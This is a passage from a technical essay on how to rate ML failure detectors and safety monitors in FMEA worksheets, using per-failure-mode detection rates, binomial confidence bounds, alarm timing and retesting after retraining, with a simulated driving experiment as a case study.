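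The main confidence score was the margin, the difference between the two highest class scores. With this score, the acceptance rate of the worst group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the model. Using the highest class score alone reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among all accepted outputs by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

These gaps are measured over all images in a group, so they are not detection rates for failures. To check whether the detector accepts too many of a group's failures, Sahoo and colleagues compared it with a reference that Jones and colleagues had also used. The reference accepts the same number of wrong and correct outputs overall as the real detector but ignores the groups, so its expected detection rate and false alarm rate are the same in every group. With the margin and one of the models, the error rate among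 accepted outputs in the worst group was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

The background partly explains the difference. When Sahoo and colleagues swapped the background behind the same bird, the margin changed. A large margin can therefore mean that the background fits the predicted class, even if the bird does not. This is fairly direct evidence that the same background can mislead both the classifier and the detector.

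The result did not carry over to the other data set, NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six kinds of surroundings. The worst group's error rate with the margin was not clearly above the reference, but using the highest class score instead raised that group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points. A team therefore cannot assume that the fairer score in a published study will also be fairer in its own product.

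Sahoo and colleagues also derive a link between the acceptance gap and AUROC. If a group makes up a share π of the images, and A is the probability that a random image from the group has higher confidence than a random image from outside it, then

average gap over all acceptance rates = (1 − π) × (½ − A).

With π = 10% and A = 0.3, the group's acceptance rate is on average 18 percentage points below the overall rate. The gap at the product's threshold could be much larger or smaller, for the same reason that an ordinary AUROC does not give a detection rate.

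The groups themselves may be too broad. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find groups in medical data, and the differences between them were larger than those between groups based on recorded information. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups. In one group, the classifier found 98.4% of the positive cases but correctly recognised only 1.7% of the negative ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that checking only broad groups misses differences between smaller ones, and that rejection based on confidence disproportionately affects small groups. An FMEA row can hide a poorly detected subgroup, just as the overall score can hide a poorly detected row.

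### A rate for each row

The most direct remedy is to calculate a detection rate for every row. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends a similar breakdown by sensitive attributes such as sex or age. In the running example, the team would enter D = 3 in the mild row and D = 8 in the severe one. With a single threshold, the false alarm rate does not need to be split by row, because false alarms occur on correct outputs, which belong to no failure mode.

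Teams that still want one number for the whole detector, for example to compare two products, could use the lowest detection rate in any row, here 30%. Good rates on other modes can't hide a badly detected one in this number, but it ignores severity, so it may come from a minor failure such as confusing two species of tree. It also tends to be too low when each row has few failures. If ten modes each have 20 failures and the detector truly catches 75% of every mode, the lowest measured rate will average about 60%.

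Equal detection rates across failure modes are not a sufficient goal either, because a detector that raises alarms at random has the same expected rate for every mode. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared each confidence score with a margin with added random noise. For one of the three models on NICO++, the noisy margin matched or beat the highest class score on both the acceptance gap and the overall error rate.

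*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* instead proposes training the classifier to satisfy the sufficiency criterion, under which outputs with the same score are equally likely to be wrong in every group. A threshold then marks the same probability of error for all groups. The paper proves that this criterion can ensure that rejection improves performance in every group. Satisfying the criterion would not equalize detection rates, because a group whose failures mostly have moderate scores could still have more of them accepted.

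### Severity-weighted averages

A severity-weighted average counts severe failures more heavily. With nₖ failures in mode k, a detection rate of dₖ and a weight of vₖ,

weighted detection rate = Σ vₖnₖdₖ / Σ vₖnₖ.

If a severe failure counts as much as ten mild ones, the weighted rate in the running example is (1,474 + 300) / (1,900 + 1,000) = 61.2%. With a weight of 100, it is 37.6%. Using the severity ratings as weights (S = 3 for mild failures and S = 9 for severe ones) is less effective, because the rate is then 71.1%, which still gives D = 3.

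Even a very large weight can leave a bad mode hidden if there are several severe modes. Suppose the 100 severe failures consist of 80 pedestrians that the classifier labels as roadside objects and 20 stop signs that it reads as speed limits. Another detector catches the same number of mild failures, all the pedestrians and none of the stop signs:

| Summary | Running example | Detector that misses every stop sign |
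|---|---|---|
| Total detection rate | 75.2% | 77.7% |
| Weighted rate, severe failures count 10 times | 61.2% | 78.4% |
| Weighted rate, severe failures count 100 times | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| Lowest rate of any mode | 30% | 0% |

The second detector has a better weighted rate than the first, and its rate approaches 80% as the weight on the severe modes increases. No common weight for these modes can reveal the missed stop signs, because pedestrians outnumber stop signs four to one. In an FMEA with separate rows, the stop signs would get D = 10.

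Weights are more useful for estimating the harm that remains. In Guerin and colleagues' framework, a team can make the safety return depend on severity instead of treating every missed failure the same. They suggest using the perception safety analysis by Salay, Angus and Czarnecki to distinguish between errors. If a severe failure counts as ten mild ones, the 496 missed failures in the running example have a combined weight of 426 + 700 = 1,126, and the 70 severe ones account for 62% of it. The team can see from this where an improvement would help most. They should not also use the weighted total to set D, because the worksheet already has a severity rating and severity would be counted twice.

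### Separate thresholds

The detector misses 70% of severe failures. To catch more of them with a single threshold, the team would have to lower the threshold for every output. Under the normal model, catching 90% of severe failures would mean rejecting 56.4% of the correct outputs, or about 55,300.

The product can select a threshold by predicted class, but not by failure mode, because whether an output is wrong is unknown at runtime. If the severe failure is labelling a pedestrian as a roadside object, only outputs labelled "roadside object" need the lower threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the 98,000 correct outputs have this label, with the same distribution of scores as the others. The lower threshold rejects 5,640 of them instead of 500, which raises total false alarms from 4,900 to 10,040. That is a false alarm rate of about 10%, down from 56.4% with the lower threshold on all outputs, though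 it may still be too high.

Thresholds can also depend on context, such as darkness or rain, if the vehicle can measure it reliably. The team then has fewer failures to base each threshold on, and an error in measuring the context leads to the wrong threshold. The worksheet also has to record every threshold. A class-specific threshold cannot help when the network produces no output, as with the missed anatomical structures.

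### Too few severe failures

The main objection to rating each row separately is that severe failures may be too rare to measure. The running example has 100 of them, but a real test might have three or none. Sahoo and colleagues do not report a group's error rate if the system accepted fewer than 25 images from that group. This prevents misleading figures, but an FMEA team that did the same would often have no figure for its most important rows. Before giving up on measuring a row, the team can try to produce more failures of that kind.

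*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes collecting test data separately for each class of defect. Testers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting the test covers, and add images until the measure reaches its target. They then check that the component performs worse on the new images, which indicates that the images expose real weaknesses, and repeat this with other measures. In both examples, stop sign recognition and railway track detection, performance fell on the enlarged test sets.

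Deliberately collecting failures does not in itself distort a row's detection rate, because its numerator and denominator contain only failures of that mode. The risk is that the additional failures are not typical. Sahu and Carlan mention that a coverage measure might include the combination of sunshine, snow and a rainbow in one scene, and say that the team has to filter such combinations by how likely they are in practice.

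Fault injection creates failures by altering the inputs, for example with noise, blur or missing rows of pixels. It is quick, but the detector may react to the alteration rather than the error. The image-property monitor in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues rejected nearly every noisy image. A team that used such images to fill a sparse row would enter D = 1, although the monitor caught only about one in five wrong outputs on the original images.

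Simulation can produce severe situations that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. In the pedestrian experiment by Guerin and colleagues, the simulator supplied the exact position of every object, and they could repeat a scene from the same starting conditions. But a detector that looks for unfamiliar images may raise an alarm only because the scene is artificial. The team can check this by comparing false alarm rates on real and simulated images. If the detector rejects 5% of correct outputs on real images and 30% on simulated ones, its detection rate in the simulator is probably too high. Similar rates are reassuring, but they do not prove that simulated failures resemble real ones.

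Pooling related failure modes requires no artificial data. A team with four misread stop signs and 40 misread give-way signs could calculate one detection rate for all 44, as long as the detector catches both kinds about equally often. That is hard to confirm with only four stop signs. If the detector catches 75% of the misread give-way signs and none of the stop signs, the difference is probably real, because a detector that catches 75% would miss all four only 0.4% of the time. With two stop signs, it would miss both 6% of the time, so the team could easily overlook a real difference.

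FMEA teams tend to group failures by effect, but two failures with the same effect can get very different detector scores. A stop sign behind a branch may produce an uncertain output, while one with a sticker that resembles a speed limit may produce a confident one. The team should therefore pool failures that have the same cause and similar scores, even if this combines severe failures with milder ones. The team can then use the pooled detection rate in each failure mode's row, but each row keeps its own severity rating.

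## Assigning the rating from test data

In the running example, the detector caught 30 of the 100 severe failures and 1,504 of all 2,000. These counts come from one sample, so the detection rate in service could be lower even if the product and the roads stay the same. Some alarms could also come too late to help. The following procedure allows for both problems:

1. Fix the failure mode, the threshold and any persistence filter before looking at the test results.
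2. Run the detector on independent failures of that mode, and count the detected and missed ones.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the detection rate.
4. Check that the alarm and the response fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.
5. Find the level of the rating scale that contains the lower bound.
6. Record the false alarm rate at the same threshold.
7. Record the conditions under which the rating is valid.

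Step 5 needs a scale with percentages, and the D ratings below again come from the intensive care scale. The M scale also has percentages, but they refer to estimated diagnostic coverage. This is similar to a detection rate but not the same, so the lower bound can support an argument for an M rating but does not determine it.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the test contains n independent failures of one mode and the detector catches x of them. The 95% lower bound L is the solution of

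Σ C(n, j) Lʲ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from x to n.

The left side is the probability of catching x or more failures if the true detection rate were L. A lower true rate would make that result even less likely. Over many tests, the bound is above the true rate at most 5% of the time. A spreadsheet can calculate the bound as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1.

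The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual normal approximation fails when the detector catches every failure in the test, because it then gives a standard error of zero and a lower bound of 100%, even if the test included only one failure.

With no misses, the equation reduces to Lⁿ = 0.05, so the number of failures needed is ln 0.05 / ln L, rounded up. Each miss raises the number:

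| Lower bound to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

D = 1 on the intensive care scale therefore requires at least 29 failures of the mode, all detected. On the medical physics scale in the 2022 preprint by Mercolli and colleagues, D = 1 means a miss probability below 0.0001. Showing this would take 29,956 failures, all detected. At the example's error rate of 2%, the team would need about 1.5 million test inputs, even if every failure belonged to that one mode.

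The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 90% confidence, 22 failures without a miss would be enough for a lower bound of 90%. A worksheet with many rows is a reason to use a higher confidence level, because among 20 rows with 95% bounds, up to one bound on average will be above the true rate. To keep the chance of any such error below 5%, the team could use 99.75% confidence for each row, which raises the number of failures needed without a miss from 29 to 57.

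The team also has to decide in advance how many failures to test. If it keeps collecting until it has 29 detections in a row, even a mediocre detector will eventually pass.

### Why neighbouring frames count for fewer

The formula treats each failure as a separate trial. If a test contains 29 consecutive frames of the same misclassified pedestrian and the detector flags all of them, the team has learned little more than it would from one frame. The lower bound is 90% for 29 detections out of 29, but only 5% for one out of one.

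A rough correction divides the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same scene. Suppose the 100 severe failures were ten frames from each of ten scenes:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent failures | Detected | Lower bound | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 22.5% | 8 |
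| 0.5 | 18 | 5 | 11.6% | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 8.7% | 10 |

The team rarely knows ρ before the test, so it is simpler to count each scene once, as detected if the alarm came in time and as missed otherwise. The inputs in the running example are separate scenes, so all 100 failures count.

### The severe mode and the aggregate

The procedure gives very different ratings for the severe failures and for the total:

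| | Severe failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 30 of 100 | 1,504 of 2,000 |
| Detection rate | 30.0% | 75.2% |
| 95% lower bound | 22.5% | 73.6% |
| 95% upper bound | 38.4% | 76.8% |
| D | 8 | 3 |

The measured 30% was on the boundary between D = 7 and D = 8, and the lower bound gives a rating of 8. The upper bound for severe failures is far below the lower bound for the total, so the small number of severe failures does not explain the difference between the two columns.

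### When the alarm comes too late

Köhler and Bertsche's *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses* describes a similar timing rule for hardware under ISO 26262, where engineers must not count a safety measure as effective if its fault handling time exceeds the fault-tolerant time interval. For FMEA-MSR, AIAG (2020) requires the team to determine both intervals, and the effectiveness of the monitoring and response, before rating M.

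Suppose the system reacts only after K alarms in a row, the camera delivers f frames a second, and the reaction takes r seconds after the last of these alarms. Counting from the first wrong output,

handling time ≥ (K − 1)/f + r.

With three alarms at ten frames a second, the added delay is 2/10 = 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. If r is 0.35 seconds and the fault-tolerant time interval is 0.5 seconds, the results are:

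| Alarms required | Shortest handling time | Within 0.5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 s | Yes |
| 2 | 0.45 s | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 s | No, so M = 10 |

The filter that requires three alarms gets M = 10 even if the detector flags every frame of every failure. A camera running at 20 frames per second would shorten the delay to 0.1 seconds and the handling time to 0.45 seconds. But frames closer together look more alike, so the filter would remove fewer false alarms.

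Some functions allow no time for a filter. In an example by Köhler and Bertsche, a driver can tolerate a loss of steering assistance for no longer than 100 milliseconds. A filter that needs three frames, at ten frames per second, would take 200 milliseconds before the reaction could start.

Even if this check passes, some alarms can come too late. Suppose the interval is 0.7 seconds and r is still 0.35 seconds. The third alarm in a row then has to come by the fourth frame. If the detector flags each frame independently with a probability of 75.2%, this happens in 0.752³ × (1 + 0.248) = 53.1% of cases. The earlier calculation for ten-frame failures gave 91.7% because it counted alarms as late as the tenth frame. In step 2, the team therefore has to count a late alarm as a miss.

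Köhler and Bertsche consider the strict rule too coarse for intermittent checks and derive a calculation that gives them partial credit. This makes sense for faults that can stay dormant. A weak car battery, for example, may do no harm until the driver swerves while other equipment is drawing a lot of power, so even a slow check may find the fault first. A wrong label can affect the vehicle's behaviour immediately, so this reasoning does not apply to most classifier failures.

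### Changed conditions and unrepresentative tests

The confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error. In the earlier example with more night driving, the same detector on the same classifier caught 60.4% of the failures, far below the lower bound of 73.6%. More test data from the original conditions would have raised that bound towards 75.2%, making it even more misleading.

Sahu and Carlan list several reasons why test results are hard to extrapolate to service. The data may be biased or unbalanced, may not represent real operating conditions, or may contain too few critical scenarios. They also point out that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any hardware fault, requires the data to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. A team can at least record what its test contained. Guerin and colleagues define Safety Gain over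 the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the system was designed, and a detection rate similarly needs a statement of the conditions it covers.

A change in the vehicle can also invalidate a rating. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines a safety shield, a mechanism that overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. The shield relies on a calculated braking distance. When the researchers changed the vehicle's mass and braking force without updating the shield, collisions occurred, mostly with heavy vehicles and weak brakes.

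Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions across the whole range tested, but it also changed how often the shield intervened. With weak brakes, the longer braking distance led to more interventions, while stronger brakes gave the controller more freedom and it reached its goal more often. A shield checks actions, whereas a failure detector checks outputs such as labels, but after repairing either one, the team has to remeasure the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

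### Retraining the monitored component

Retraining the monitored model can invalidate the rating even if the roads, the vehicle and the detector stay the same. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) explains why with a simple model of a program and a checker. The checker receives each input together with the program's output. A different program can produce different outputs for the same inputs, so the checker's detection rate can change.

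They illustrate this with a program that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2. The checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or exceeds the input by more than a small tolerance, so it can only catch results that are too high. The detection rate could be close to 100% for a program whose wrong results are always too high, but it would be zero for one whose wrong results are always too low.

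In the running example, suppose retraining eliminates 1,000 failures that the detector used to catch and changes nothing else. The classifier now makes 1,000 errors, and the detector catches 504 of them. The detection rate falls from 75.2% to 50.4%, with a lower bound of about 48%, and D for the total goes from 3 to 6. The product is no less safe, because 496 failures go undetected both before and after. But if the team kept the old rate, it would expect 248 undetected failures (24.8% of 1,000), which is half the real number.

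A better classifier also leaves fewer failures to test the detector on. If only 20 failures of a mode remain and the detector catches all of them, the lower bound is 86%, so the best rating the team can support is D = 2.

### An experiment with a simulated car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether training a controller further could make its monitor less effective. A neural network drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A separate monitor used laser measurements and conventional software to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and triggered emergency braking when a collision was imminent. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged.

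The researchers tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four traffic levels and four random seeds. They first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car reached its destination or crashed. They then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard.

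The share of crashes that the monitor prevented, which the paper calls its coverage, includes the response as well as the detection. An alarm that did not stop the car in time counted as a failure. The table compares C2 with C5, the most trained version:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Share prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
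| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. C5's additional training had mostly eliminated the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent. On the intensive care scale, the point estimates for normal traffic correspond to D = 3 for C2 and D = 5 for C5.

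Multiplying a new controller's crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor missed with an earlier controller can underestimate the crashes that remain. In Terrosi and colleagues' data, C5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels, but a calculation using the monitor's results with C2 gives 0.107, which is 39% too low. The false alarm rate would not have revealed the error, because it was between 0.5% and 0.9% with both controllers.

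The size of the effect is specific to this experiment. The controllers were far too unsafe for any real car, the monitor could not cause accidents, and the five versions came from a single training process. In normal traffic, the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could easily be due to chance. Not every improvement to the controller made the monitor less effective. From C3 to C4, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.66 to 0.54 per kilometre in normal traffic, and the share of crashes it prevented rose slightly, from 69% to 72%.

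Terrosi and colleagues claim that such surprises can happen but do not say how common they are. This possibility is enough to rule out copying an old rating to a retrained component without a new test. They conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than assessing each separately.

### A fixed table or expert judgement

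An organisation could adopt one table that converts every lower bound into a rating. Two teams with the same counts and the same confidence level would then enter the same D, which the adjectives of the classic scale cannot ensure. A fixed table also makes it harder to choose a rating just to get a desired priority.

A table can only convert what the team has measured. If the test contained no snow, the rating would not reflect any effect of snow, though an engineer who knows that the detector relies on road markings would expect it to do worse in snow. Experts can also judge a failure mode that has no test data, whereas the table would always give it D = 10 because the lower bound is zero.

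However, expert judgement has a poor record on a closely related question. Popov and Strigini recall that many engineers expected independently developed versions of a program to fail independently, until experiments and theory showed they were wrong. They find that people tend to place similar confidence in checkers, because a checker is simpler than the program it checks and does a different job. Such confidence is even less justified for a failure detector that shares training data with its classifier.

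It therefore seems best to treat the rating from the table as the most favourable one the team may enter. Experts can make the rating worse if they give a reason, but they need new test data to make it better. However, many rows with little or no data will get D = 10, so D will not help to rank them, though those rows show where the team needs to collect more failures. For M, the percentages in the AIAG-VDA handbook are a starting point, but experts still have to judge how far a detection rate can be used in place of diagnostic coverage, within the limit set by the timing rule.

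The team should also record the detection rate and its interval next to the rating, because D = 8 alone does not reveal whether the evidence was 30 failures out of 100 or 3,000 out of 10,000. The interval has its own risk, since a reader may take it to cover changes in conditions as well as chance. A complete entry for the severe mode, with the timing for a system that reacts to a single alarm, might look like this:

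| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Classifier labels a pedestrian as a roadside object |
| Configuration | Versions of classifier and detector, threshold t, no persistence filter |
| Detection rate | 30 of 100 separate scenes, 30.0% |
| Interval | 22.5% to 38.4%, from two 95% bounds |
| Detection rating | D = 8, intensive care scale |
| False alarm rate | 4,900 of 98,000 correct outputs, 5.0% |
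| Timing | Response after 0.35 seconds, 0.5 seconds allowed |
| Conditions tested | Day and night, dry roads and rain, no snow |
| Repeat the test after | Any change to the classifier, detector, threshold, camera or area of operation |

Another team can convert the result to its own scale without repeating the test if the worksheet includes the counts. On the medical physics scale from the 2022 preprint, for example, the same entry would get D = 10.
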